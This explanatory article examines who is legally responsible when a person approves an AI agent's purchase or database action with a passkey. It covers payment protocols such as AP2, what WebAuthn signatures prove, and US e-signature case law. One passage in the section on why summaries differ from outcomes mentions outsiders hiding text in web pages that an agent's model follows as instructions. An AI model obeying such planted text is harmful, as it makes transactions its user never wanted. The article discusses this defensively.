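# Legal responsibility for AI agent actions that a person approved

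## What happens when a person approves an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out steps for a user, such as filling a shopping basket, booking a trip or running commands on a company's database. Many agents pause before a step that costs money or is hard to undo. The user then sees a short description of the proposed action (the summary) and approves or refuses it. Users often approve with a passkey, a cryptographic key that they unlock with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The executed action is what the agent or the receiving system does next, and it usually matches the summary. When it doesn't, someone may have lost money or data and will want to know what legal effect the approval had.

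Few courts have ruled on AI agents directly. Lawyers in the United States, the European Union and England mostly reason from older rules on signatures, payments, negligence and agency. In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company with power to bind someone else, as a broker can bind a client, so calling an AI system an "agent" does not by itself make it one in law.

### Paying agents in late 2026

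ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents buy things with a user's card, is a simple example of the approval step. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It launched on 13 November 2026, at first only for US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that OpenAI and Visa had announced a broader plan in June for agents to pay any merchant that accepts Visa, within limits the user sets.

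The sums people spend through AI agents are still tiny. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Agent orders are growing fast, but from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention firm Forter, puts them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218, based on the firm's own network of merchants. People also seem readier to browse with AI than to pay with it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. Low volume is probably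 one reason courts have had so few cases to decide.

### Two invented cases

Maya asks her agent to find a hotel for a weekend. Her phone shows "Hotel Aurora, refundable, €480", and she approves with her fingerprint. The agent books a non-refundable room. When her plans change, she cancels, and the hotel keeps the money. In a variant, the charge on her card is €1,480.

In the other case, an engineer at a company that stores data for its clients uses an agent to clean up a database. The agent proposes to "delete old test records" and the engineer approves, but the command erases a client's live data. The client never saw the request and had no say in approving it.

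### From instruction to record

Maya's booking goes through six steps.

1. She types an instruction, probably a loose one: somewhere quiet, under €500, and she may have to cancel.
2. The agent makes a plan. It searches, compares rooms and fills a basket on the hotel's system, and Maya sees little of this.
3. The agent's software composes the summary. A page of booking conditions shrinks to one line, and a wrong word can slip in here while the basket holds something else.
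4. The phone asks for her fingerprint. In ChatGPT Wallet, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before this check.
5. The booking goes through. With ChatGPT Wallet the card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card.
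6. Records remain. ChatGPT Wallet creates one of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The hotel has a reservation, the bank has a transaction, and the company behind the agent may have logs of the steps in between.

Some systems connect those records better than others. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wrote in May 2026 that today's payment infrastructure is built for a human at checkout and offers limited support for evidence of what a user intended. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard meant to supply that evidence. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance.

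Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the checkout (the final basket), and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary predictable code with no language model. The trusted surface is separate from the agent because the specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". It shows the purchase, takes the user's fingerprint and signs two mandates, which record what the user allows the agent to buy or do. The merchant receives the mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive the mandate for the money. A hash, a short string computed from the checkout that changes if the checkout is altered, ties both mandates to the same basket. Signed receipts come back at the end, and in a dispute the parties can compare them with the mandates.

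AP2 would probably catch the €1,480 charge, because the amount would no longer match the mandate. A problem with the refund term would be harder to catch, because the specification leaves the contents of the checkout to merchants and other standards. A hotel could sign a basket with no cancellation terms, and every check would still pass.

The signature also does not have to be Maya's. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. Such a signature shows that the company vouched for Maya's approval, which is weaker evidence if she blames the company.

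Most agent orders don't seem to use a commerce protocol. Forter found that only 20% did in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest presumably went through ordinary checkout pages, which leaves company logs and the merchant's order as the main evidence. AP2 also doesn't help in the engineer's case, where the summary was an English phrase, the executed action was a command in code, and only the agent's own software connected the two.

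### Who takes part, and what they can see

| Party | Role | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction and approves the summary | The summary, and the full terms only by opening another page |
| Agent provider | Supplies the agent and usually designs the approval screen | The instruction, the agent's steps, the summary and the approval, if it keeps logs |
| Model developer | Trains the language model inside the agent; sometimes the same company as the provider | Text that passes through the model, if it runs the model itself |
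| Merchant | Sells the room and sets its terms | Its own offer and the incoming order, but not the conversation behind it |
| Bank | Issues the card and pays the merchant | Amount, payee and payment credentials, but rarely the cancellation terms |
| Injured outsider | Suffers from an action it had no part in | Nothing until the harm appears |

The engineer's employer has a further role, that of deployer, a business that uses an agent in its own operations.

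Maya's bank can compare €480 with €1,480, but it can't tell from its own records whether she agreed to a refundable room. To protect privacy, AP2 limits what the bank sees, and its current version has no automatic way for a bank to fetch the mandate that covers the goods.

The table leaves out the agent because nobody can sue software. It is not a legal person in the United States, the European Union or England, and it has no money to pay damages. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to look to the company or individual that deployed the agent and to ask whether they authorised its conduct, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). In California, a statute known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who built, changed or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system acted on its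 own. PayPal's account of AP2 ties accountability to "real-world entities" and gives the user, the merchant and the card issuer as examples. It does not list the agent provider, even though the provider's software may have written the false line. AP2's own documentation does include the agent's developer among the candidates for accountability.

A merchant may refuse to deal with an agent even if the user approved its action. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. In March a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging into Amazon accounts at the account holders' direction. The court found their permission insufficient without Amazon's, according to PYMNTS, and by June the case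 was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerns access to computer systems and does not settle who pays when an agent the merchant allows buys the wrong thing.

### Four questions in one tap

It is easy to hear "she approved it" as the end of the argument. The phrase runs together four separate questions.

Authentication is about whether it was Maya who tapped, on her own device. Attribution is about whose act it is in law, which can differ from who physically did it. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, a law-firm note from April 2026, raises the case of an agent that clicks "I agree" on a website its user has never visited. A court may still have to decide whether the user accepted the terms. Authorisation is about what the person consented to, which for Maya was a refundable room at €480. Liability is about who ends up paying.

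Nobody disputes that Maya tapped to confirm the €1,480 payment or that the fingerprint was hers, but she had agreed to only €480. The valid fingerprint lets the bank show that the payment was authenticated, but it doesn't settle who bears the extra €1,000. That loss could fall on the bank, the hotel or the agent provider, or on Maya if she was careless enough under the law.

People in the trade use "authentication" and "authorization" loosely. A Sheppard Mullin note uses "authentication" for checking that the agent is genuine and belongs to a known user, and says little under that heading about the person's fingerprint. The same note predicts disputes in which a customer calls a charge "unauthorized" because the agent misunderstood a preference, while the bank and merchant consider the purchase valid. Both sides may be describing the events correctly, because the customer is referring to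 the instruction and the bank to the payment.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives an example of that gap. A family gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The family had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that existing dispute procedures do not clearly establish who bears such a loss. Maya is better placed than the family because she can point to one false word on a screen, whereas much of their complaint is about poor judgment.

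### One booking or a standing mandate

Maya approved one booking. She could instead have told her agent to book any refundable room under €500 as soon as one became available. That would be a standing mandate, meaning consent in advance to any action within certain limits. Visa describes limits that either a consumer or a business can set, such as spending caps and thresholds above which the agent must ask for approval.

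In AP2's version, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then signs an "open" mandate containing the limits, and the agent later signs the finished purchase with its own key. A merchant who is unsure whether an order fits the mandate can require the user to return and confirm it. One example in AP2's documentation is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A computer can easily check the price limit, but it would have more difficulty judging whether the tickets are "close to the main stage."

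The two kinds of approval also leave different evidence. After a single approval, the parties can compare the purchase with the summary the person saw. Under a standing mandate, the person never saw a summary of the actual purchase, so the parties argue instead about what the limits meant and whether the agent stayed within them.

ChatGPT Wallet currently requires users to approve each purchase, but OpenAI expects them to eventually let the agent buy without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman thinks approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't, and calls an agent that needs it "a faster checkout button". If Wagman is right, cases like Maya's belong to a transitional period in shopping. Cases like the engineer's may continue for longer, because employers have good reason to want a person to check before an agent deletes anything.

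### Why the summary and the outcome differ

The passkey record could look the same in every version of Maya's story, so the cause has to come from other evidence.

A person may approve an AI agent's action without reading the screen. If the screen described a purchase as "non-refundable" and she tapped "approve" out of habit, the summary was accurate, and the purchase differed only from what she had in mind.

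The agent may have made a mistake. The hotel's page may have listed two rates, and the agent put the cheaper one in the basket but the conditions of the more expensive one in the summary. In the engineer's case, the agent may have mistaken a live table for a test table, or run the right command while connected to the wrong database.

The fault may also lie with whoever supplied the data. If the hotel's own system labelled the room refundable but its booking conditions ruled out refunds, the agent passed on what it was given. The client whose records were erased could likewise be at fault if its own staff had filed live records under "test".

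An outsider may have interfered with the agent, for instance by hiding text in a web page that the language model then followed as an instruction. Sheppard Mullin warns that manipulated agents can make transactions that technically follow the user's preset rules but do not reflect what the user wants. The outsider is to blame but usually cannot be found, so the remaining parties have to bear the loss.

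Whichever of these causes made the summary wrong, the person may also have had the correct details on screen. For example, Maya's banking app may have asked her to confirm €1,480, or the engineer's window may have displayed the full command, including the name of the live database, under the summary. The summary is still wrong, but the bank, the provider or the client can cite those details against the person who approved the action.

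## What does a passkey approval prove?

When Maya touches the fingerprint sensor, her phone creates a digital signature that the agent provider can keep and produce in a dispute. The signature is good evidence that someone able to unlock her passkey was present and approved a request. But an ordinary passkey signature contains nothing about the hotel, the price or the refund terms, and newer designs add only some of these details.

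### What an ordinary passkey signs

Passkeys follow a web standard known as WebAuthn. The current version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became final on 25 August 2026. (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web.)

When Maya sets up a passkey, her phone generates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays on her phone or in the service that copies her passkeys between devices. The public key goes to the provider's server, which can use it to check her signatures but not to make them. Each approval takes five steps.

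1. The server sends a challenge, a string of random bytes that it uses only once, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
2. The browser writes the client data, a short record of the challenge, the type of request and the web address it came from.
3. The authenticator, the part of the phone that holds the private key, asks for Maya's fingerprint. It writes the authenticator data, which identify the website and include two yes-or-no flags. "User presence" means that someone physically responded, for instance by touching a button. "User verification" means that the device also checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN.
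4. The authenticator signs both records with the private key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the web address is right and that the flags it requires are on.

If A stands for the authenticator data, C for the client data and ‖ for joining two strings, the signature is

Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Nobody can alter the challenge or the web address afterwards without breaking the signature. The summary, however, is in neither A nor C. If Maya's phone had shown "Hotel Aurora, non-refundable, €1,480", the signature would have covered the same things, apart from a new random challenge.

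The provider can record that it sent this challenge with that summary. But the record is an ordinary company log from the party whose software wrote the summary.

The introduction to W3C's standard could mislead a court because it describes the passkey response as proof of "the presence and consent of the user". Under the standard's narrower definitions, a user who gives a fingerprint consents to a "ceremony" proceeding. The ceremony here is the authentication itself, so consenting to it is separate from consenting to a purchase.

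The flags have limits too. By default, a website prefers user verification but doesn't require it, so a device that lacks it can respond after confirming only that someone is present. W3C also treats everyone who shares an authenticator as the same user. If Maya's partner can unlock her phone with his own fingerprint, the server can't tell his approval from hers.

### Tying the signature to a transaction

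Engineers have long wanted an approval to confirm the transaction as well as the person's identity. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) proposed sending the user the details of a transaction and collecting a response specific to it, such as consent to pay $1,000 to a named company for a named product.

One way to do this with existing passkeys is to compute the challenge from the transaction. The security company Thales offers this for payments and signing documents. Its software derives the challenge from a text, and the app shows users the text before they sign. If Maya's provider worked this way, it could later show that a particular text existed before she signed and that nobody has changed it since.

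The method would also work for the engineer. The employer's system could compute the challenge from the exact command and the name of the database, and the engineer could not later claim to have approved a different command. But the engineer read "delete old test records" and may never have opened the code that the signature would cover.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) lists several drawbacks of putting transaction details in a WebAuthn challenge. This misuses a field meant to stop replay attacks, and each bank would probably have to invent its own format. More important for a dispute, WebAuthn has no rule for displaying what a challenge contains, so only the app's maker can vouch that the text appeared on the screen.

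### Payee and amount in the browser's own window

In Secure Payment Confirmation, the design in that W3C document, the merchant passes the payment details to the browser, which shows them in a window that the merchant's page can't bypass. When Maya uses her passkey, the signature covers the payee, the amount and the card as well as the challenge. Her bank then compares each of these with what the browser should have displayed. The latest version is a draft dated 2 July 2026, which W3C labels a work in progress.

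W3C gives the example of a merchant that asks the bank for $100 but has the browser show the customer $1. The bank can catch this because the signed amount is $1. In most online payments today, the bank has to trust that the merchant's page displayed the right amount.

In Maya's case, suppose the browser's window showed €480 and the hotel then asked for €1,480. The bank would see the mismatch and should refuse the payment. It would be worse for her if the agent's summary showed €480 but the browser's window showed €1,480, and she confirmed both without noticing the difference. All the bank's checks would succeed, and the bank would hold her signature on the higher amount.

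None of the signed fields has a place for cancellation terms, so a non-refundable room at €480 passes every check. The signature also depends on the browser displaying the details correctly, because the authenticator receives only a hash of them and can't display them itself.

### Signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, can cover much more of a booking because its mandates refer to the merchant's whole checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for online catalogues and checkouts, requires merchants who use it with AP2 to have the full checkout, including the merchant's signature, in the checkout mandate. Maya's signature then covers the hotel's, and each side can hold the other to the same checkout.

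| Detail | Ordinary passkey | Secure Payment Confirmation | AP2 payment mandate | AP2 checkout mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | No | Yes | Yes | If the merchant includes it |
| Amount | No | Yes | Yes | If the merchant includes it |
| Card | No | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
| Room or goods | No | No | Only through a hash | If the merchant includes them |
| Refund terms | No | No | Only through a hash | If the merchant includes them |

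The hash alone doesn't let the bank read the checkout.

Refund terms do fit into an AP2 checkout. An example in AP2's documentation, a pair of trainers for $199, has a line for the return policy that reads "30-day returns". A hotel could write "refundable" or "non-refundable" in the same place. What the mandate is worth to Maya depends on what the hotel wrote:

- If the checkout said "refundable" and the hotel kept her money anyway, she has the hotel's own signature on the promise.
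- If it said "non-refundable" and the approval screen displayed this, the mandate counts against her, even if the agent had told her the opposite in the chat.
- If it contained only a link to the booking conditions, the signature covers the web address but not the page behind it, which the hotel could later change. W3C draws a similar distinction for card icons: if the image itself is part of the signed data, the bank has evidence of what the browser displayed.
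- If it left the terms out, the mandate can't help either side on the refund.

A standing mandate has a related gap. AP2 defines limits on things like the merchant, items, amount, total budget and date, so a mandate can require "under €500" but has no limit for refundability. Maya's agent could work around this if the hotel gave the refundable rate its own item number, because a mandate can list acceptable items. Otherwise someone would have to define a new kind of limit, which AP2 allows.

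The approval screen has to convert even the amount into a form a person can read. AP2's payment mandates store money in the currency's smallest unit, so €480 is stored as 48000. The units are easy to confuse, even in AP2's own documentation, which defines the maximum in a spending limit as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in one example. Software that confused cents with euros would display a price a hundred times too high or too low, and the signature would still be valid.

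AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop outsiders from planting instructions for an agent, so it relies on signatures and limits to contain the damage. If an agent makes a bad choice, the merchant's signature still establishes what the merchant offered, and the limits cap the loss. This protects Maya's budget better than her preferences, since the agent could book a non-refundable room she doesn't want and stay under her €500 limit.

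### Recording the instruction as well

Maya's best evidence about the refund may be her original request. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the provider has the instruction and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

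Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to supply such a link. According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. A merchant or bank sees only the parts it needs. Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that sets out what the agent may do and Verifiable Intent as the one that proves it, though each can work without the other.

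If Maya's recorded instruction included "refundable" and the recorded transaction included "non-refundable", anyone could see the conflict. But both records would need to include the refund terms, and Maya had typed only that she might have to cancel. The software would have to turn that into a requirement for a refundable rate, and she would have to notice if it didn't.

Both designs are at an early stage. The published text of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a version 0.1 draft. Mastercard contributed it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, alongside Google's AP2. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* treats them as a foundation that its payments working group will evaluate and develop, so neither is a finished FIDO standard. A second FIDO group is working on how users can let agents sign in and act for them without handing over their passwords or keys.

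Fortune reports that the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do. The shirt buyer lacks a chain of evidence across the provider, the retailer and the payment service, and the bill would not expressly require one.

### Signing free text

The simplest technical fix would be a passkey that can display any text and sign it. A WebAuthn extension to do this has been under discussion for years.

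Rolf Lindemann, posting as rlin1, proposed one version in *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*. A security key with its own screen would show the text and include it in what it signed. If the key had no screen, the browser would show the text and add it to the client data, much as Secure Payment Confirmation does. The first arrangement gives better evidence because the device that signs the text also displays it.

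That proposal ended without adoption in April 2025. In October, at the request of FIDO's working group, Lindemann (2025), in *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)*, asked the WebAuthn group to reopen the question. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* lists the additions in the August 2026 version, and a confirmation extension is not among them.

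One comment on *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* explains the reluctance. Browser makers accept a payment window because its contents are narrow and people recognise them as a payment. With free text, users would have to understand that the gesture they use to log in now also signs a statement. According to the comment, browser makers could solve this, but only with a lot of design work. The worry seems fair, since people who tap from habit are the most likely to sign a statement without reading it.

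*Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) describes an experimental extension, previewSign, that creates a separate key for signing documents and other data. No stable browser supported it in September 2026. *OASNT* (2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, would record a single human authorisation together with the text that the person read just before giving it. Such a record would preserve "delete old test records" word for word, but someone would still have to judge whether the phrase fairly described the command.

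### "What you see is what you sign"

Engineers use this phrase for the principle that the signed data should match what the person saw. Dvořák (2024) invoked it in support of the confirmation extension, warning that passkey-based systems would otherwise struggle to comply with banking rules. (EU law, for example, requires the authentication of most electronic payments to be specific to an amount and a payee.)

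A signature can show that a key signed a certain file, but not how the file looked on a screen. In a dispute under AP2, an investigator verifies the signatures, recomputes the hash of the checkout and matches the receipts to the mandates. After that, according to the specification, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That claim goes beyond the checks, which only compare files with other files. Anyone who uses the mandates as evidence of what the user saw must also trust the approval screen, which AP2 allows the agent's supplier to provide. Displays can also be manipulated, so a valid signature leaves some doubt about what the person saw.

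Suppose, though, that the screen worked perfectly and showed "Hotel Aurora, €480" in large type, with "Rate NR2, conditions apply" below it. Every word is true and Maya signed all of it, but she still may not have understood that she couldn't cancel. Whether a summary is fair depends on what it leaves out, how prominent the important parts are and whether the reader can be expected to understand them. A signed mandate preserves the words so that someone else can judge them.

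Displaying everything is not a good answer either. If the screen showed the hotel's full booking conditions, the signature would cover every term, but Maya would probably read none of them. The engineer has the same problem with a long command. A summary is useful because it leaves things out, but someone has to choose what to omit. In most of these systems, the provider or the merchant makes that choice.

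### Two meanings of non-repudiation

AP2's documentation promises a "non-repudiable" audit trail. To an engineer, this means that if a signature passes the check with Maya's public key, it came from the matching private key, unless someone has broken the signature method itself. The provider holds only the public key, so it could not have forged the signature. A password gives weaker protection, because anyone who learns it can type it in and leave the same record as its owner.

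A lawyer asks whether Maya can still deny that the transaction is hers or that it binds her. She can accept all the mathematics and still dispute the facts around it.

A passkey signature is linked to a person only through the passkey's registration. In one of W3C's examples, the bank confirms a customer's identity with a code sent by text message before it adds a passkey. If the wrong person passed that check, every later signature from that passkey would still verify. A passkey can also exist on several devices at once, and W3C reports concerns that such copies don't satisfy some regulators' requirements for proof that the customer had a particular device. Secure Payment Confirmation therefore adds a second key that stays on one device. This helps establish which phone approved the payment but doesn't identify who was using it.

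If the provider signed the mandate with its own key instead of hers, the mathematics proves nothing about Maya at all.

Even if she admits that it was her phone and her finger, she may say that the screen never showed "non-refundable", or showed it only behind a link. The signature helps the other side only as far as a court trusts the software that produced the screen.

Finally, the customer can dispute that she consented, even though she may agree with every record. She saw the €480 price and tapped to approve it, but she didn't read the line in the hotel's signed checkout that said "non-refundable" because the agent had just told her the room was refundable. No signature method can determine whether her tap was consent to the hotel's terms. Legal systems differ on which side has to prove what about a signature. In practice, a screenshot of the agent's message may help her more than any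 passkey record.

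## Is a passkey approval a binding signature?

A passkey approval can be a binding signature. American, EU and English law all accept almost any electronic act, including touching a fingerprint sensor, as a signature if the person meant to sign with it. But a signature binds someone only to the record they signed. Maya and the hotel disagree about whether she signed the line she read on her phone or the booking conditions behind it.

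The hotel may not need her signature, because a hotel booking is normally valid without one. The hotel could argue that she agreed by her conduct, though a signature is the easiest way to prove that she agreed.

### The American definition

The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that is connected to a contract or other record and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, has nearly the same definition. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted UETA, and New York's own statute has a definition that conforms to E-SIGN's.

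Under both statutes, a court cannot reject a signature merely because it is electronic, but ordinary contract law still determines whether the parties made a deal and on what terms.

A passkey approval is clearly a process. UETA's drafters thought that a voice on an answering machine could be a signature, and they expressly included digital signatures made with a private key.

The process must also be attached to a record or "logically associated" with it. An ordinary passkey signature doesn't cover the summary. But the definition doesn't require a cryptographic link, so the provider's own log could be enough if a court trusts it.

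The summary might not be a record. Under UETA, a record is information that someone has stored and can retrieve, and the drafters excluded anything that survives only in human memory. If the provider kept the order but not the line Maya read, the hotel could argue that her tap signed only the order. UETA also makes a record unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevented the recipient from saving or printing it. An approval screen that blocked screenshots and left no copy might fall under that rule. Maya could then resist bad terms that appeared on the screen, but she would still have trouble proving that the screen showed the word "refundable".

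A person has to execute or adopt the signature, and Maya did so with her finger. If the provider signed a mandate with its own key instead, the signature is the provider's, and the hotel would have to show that she had allowed the provider to sign for her.

The remaining element, intent, is the difficult one for passkeys. The drafters describe it as the intent to do "a legally significant act". They also noted, long before passkeys existed, that someone may use a private key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign".

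The engineer's approval fits the definition less well. UETA applies to transactions between two or more persons, and an employee who approves a command on the employer's own database isn't obviously dealing with anyone else. A lawyer could try to connect the approval to the employer's storage contract with the client, because UETA also covers internal records related to a transaction. But the client has little reason to care whether the engineer signed. It needs to prove who deleted its data and why, and the approval log is evidence of that with or without a signature.

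### "Log me in", "continue" or "I agree"

Maya uses the same gesture to open an app, move to the next screen and buy a hotel room, so the gesture's meaning has to come from what the screen showed her.

UETA's drafters give the example of a customer who clicks "I agree" at the last step of an order on a vendor's website. They treat the click as a signature because the circumstances indicate that the customer meant to get the goods and be bound to pay for them. Giving a fingerprint under the words "Confirm and pay €480" is very close to that example, but using one only to unlock the agent's app in the morning gives access and is not a signature.

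"Continue" is a harder case, and American courts have dealt with it mostly in disputes over website terms. The basic principle is that courts won't uphold a contract if the signer lacked sufficient notice of its terms (Troutman Pepper, 2021). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies a two-part test when nobody can show that the customer actually knew the terms. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows agreement.

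In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), visitors to two websites pressed a large "continue" button near small grey text about terms and conditions. The Ninth Circuit held that the text was too easy to miss and that nothing told visitors that pressing the button meant agreeing. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), one screen stated that "signing up" meant accepting the terms, but its button read "Continue". A divided court held that the customer had not unambiguously agreed. The company won in *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), where a notice in a mobile game stated that tapping "Play" meant agreeing to the terms. The notice named the button and explained the effect of pressing it, although "Play" sounds less like a legal commitment than "Continue".

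Access to a system is even weaker evidence of agreement. In *Harris v. TAP Worldwide* (2025), an employer relied on evidence that a new employee had used its secure online portal during onboarding. The California Court of Appeal affirmed a ruling that the employer had not established that the employee agreed to arbitrate.

On this reasoning, Maya probably agreed to buy a room at Hotel Aurora for €480. Whether she also accepted the hotel's full conditions depends on where they appeared. A grey link reading "conditions apply" is the kind of notice that failed to bind users in *Berman*. A sentence beside the fingerprint prompt, such as "By confirming, you accept that this room is non-refundable", would be much more likely to bind her.

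Agents complicate this because the person who approves may never visit the merchant's website. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) lists several acts that someone might later treat as acceptance: the original instruction, a standing setting, a confirmation in the chat, the agent's own click, a request sent from one system to another, or the payment authorisation. These acts don't all prove the same thing. For example, a payment authorisation shows that the payment system recognised the purchase, but not that the user accepted the merchant's arbitration clause.

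Patel also thinks that users of agents may have a better unconscionability argument than ordinary online shoppers. (Under the American doctrine of unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, partly because of how the parties came to agree to it.) Companies usually answer that the customer could have read the terms before clicking, which is a weaker answer if only the agent reached the page. It could still succeed, because section 14 of UETA allows an electronic agent to form a contract that nobody reviewed, and Patel expects courts to remain reluctant to strike down standard terms.

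### Whose signature, and to what effect?

Section 9 of UETA, enacted in California as Civil Code section 1633.9, separates the question of who signed from the question of what effect the signature has. The two are easy to confuse when reading a passkey log. Under subdivision (a), a signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works. Under subdivision (b), the signature's effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties.

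A passkey is a strong security procedure, but UETA creates no presumption in favor of a party that uses one. The drafters explain that the strength of a procedure affects only the weight of the evidence. In principle, a provider with an excellent passkey system has to prove the same thing as a hotel with an old email, though the provider will probably find it easier.

According to the drafters, once a signature is attributable to a person, so is the record it is part of, unless she establishes fraud, forgery or some other reason to set it aside. So if the hotel can connect Maya's tap to its checkout, it can argue that the whole checkout is attributable to her. She would reply under subdivision (b) that the checkout never appeared on her screen and that the circumstances included an agent telling her the room was refundable.

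The agent's own acts can also count as Maya's. UETA's drafters treat a program that someone uses to place orders as that person's tool. Arizona's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* makes this explicit by also attributing to a person the acts of "the person's electronic agent". A merchant in Arizona could therefore try to attribute an order to Maya without relying on her fingerprint.

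Given the reference to the parties' agreement, a provider could state in its terms of service that every passkey approval counts as the user's signature on the resulting order. The clause would help show what the user understood a tap to mean, provided she had proper notice of it, but it would do little to prove what a particular screen displayed.

### Who has to prove a denied signature?

Courts don't seem to have ruled yet on a case in which a user denies having approved an agent's action with a passkey. The closest cases are from California. In them, a company wants to send a dispute to arbitration (a private alternative to court), and the other side denies having signed the arbitration agreement.

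The California Court of Appeal's *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage* (2026) sets out three steps.

1. The company produces the agreement. A copy is enough.
2. The person who denies the signature offers some evidence against it. A sworn statement that she doesn't remember signing electronically can be enough.
3. The company must then prove that the signature was more likely than not her act.

The party relying on the signature therefore bears the final burden. *Nampeera* is unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it as authority in California courts, but these steps come from published cases.

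In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros.* (2014), a service technician sued over unpaid wages. According to Midpage's case summary, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*, the employer produced an arbitration agreement with Ruiz's electronic signature and a manager's declaration that Ruiz had signed it. Ruiz didn't recall signing it. The manager later added that employees logged in with their own ID and password, but she never explained how she knew that Ruiz himself had placed this signature, and the employer lost.

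The employer had better evidence in *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), where a doctor sued over his dismissal. Its systems consultant explained that applicants received a username and password by telephone and had to change the password at once. Orrick (2016) adds that the evidence included the date, the time and the IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection). The appeal court accepted the signature as the doctor's act because the consultant had linked it to his credentials. Midpage's *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* reports that the trial court still had to consider whether the agreement was enforceable.

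The California Court of Appeal's *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc.* (2019) is probably the most useful warning for anyone who relies on passkey logs. Rosa Fabian said she had discussed financing for her solar panels only by telephone and had never received a document to sign. The finance company had a contract with her printed name, a stamp from the signing service DocuSign, a 15-character code and the words "ID Verification Complete". The company lost because none of its evidence explained how the contract had reached her, what the code meant or how anyone had verified her identity.

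A passkey log could fail in the same way, because "User verification: true" may mean as little to a judge as "ID Verification Complete" did. The provider would need a witness to explain how the phone checks a fingerprint, how Maya's passkey was linked to her account and who else could unlock the passkey. The provider would also need to show that this signature belongs to this summary.

Other companies have failed to prove who signed a document because someone else could have used the signer's account. In *Nampeera*, two employees of a mortgage lender testified that its IT department had created their email accounts and passwords. The lender had matching DocuSign codes but couldn't show that only the two employees could have signed. Proskauer's *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC* (2024) describes a similar failure with paperwork that an employee completed online on her first day. Passkeys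 reduce this problem because an IT department doesn't learn the private key. But the problem would return if the department could add a new passkey to an engineer's account without the engineer's involvement.

An Arizona employer used several kinds of evidence to persuade a federal court to uphold a signature that an employee denied making, according to Mondaq's *Arizona District Court Underscores the Importance of Robust E-Signature Authentication*. The agreement contained the employee's name, Social Security number, date of birth and express assent. The court also referred to Arizona's rule on "secure" signatures, which must be unique to the user, verifiable, under the user's sole control and linked to the record. Such a signature may show assent even if the signer later can't remember it.

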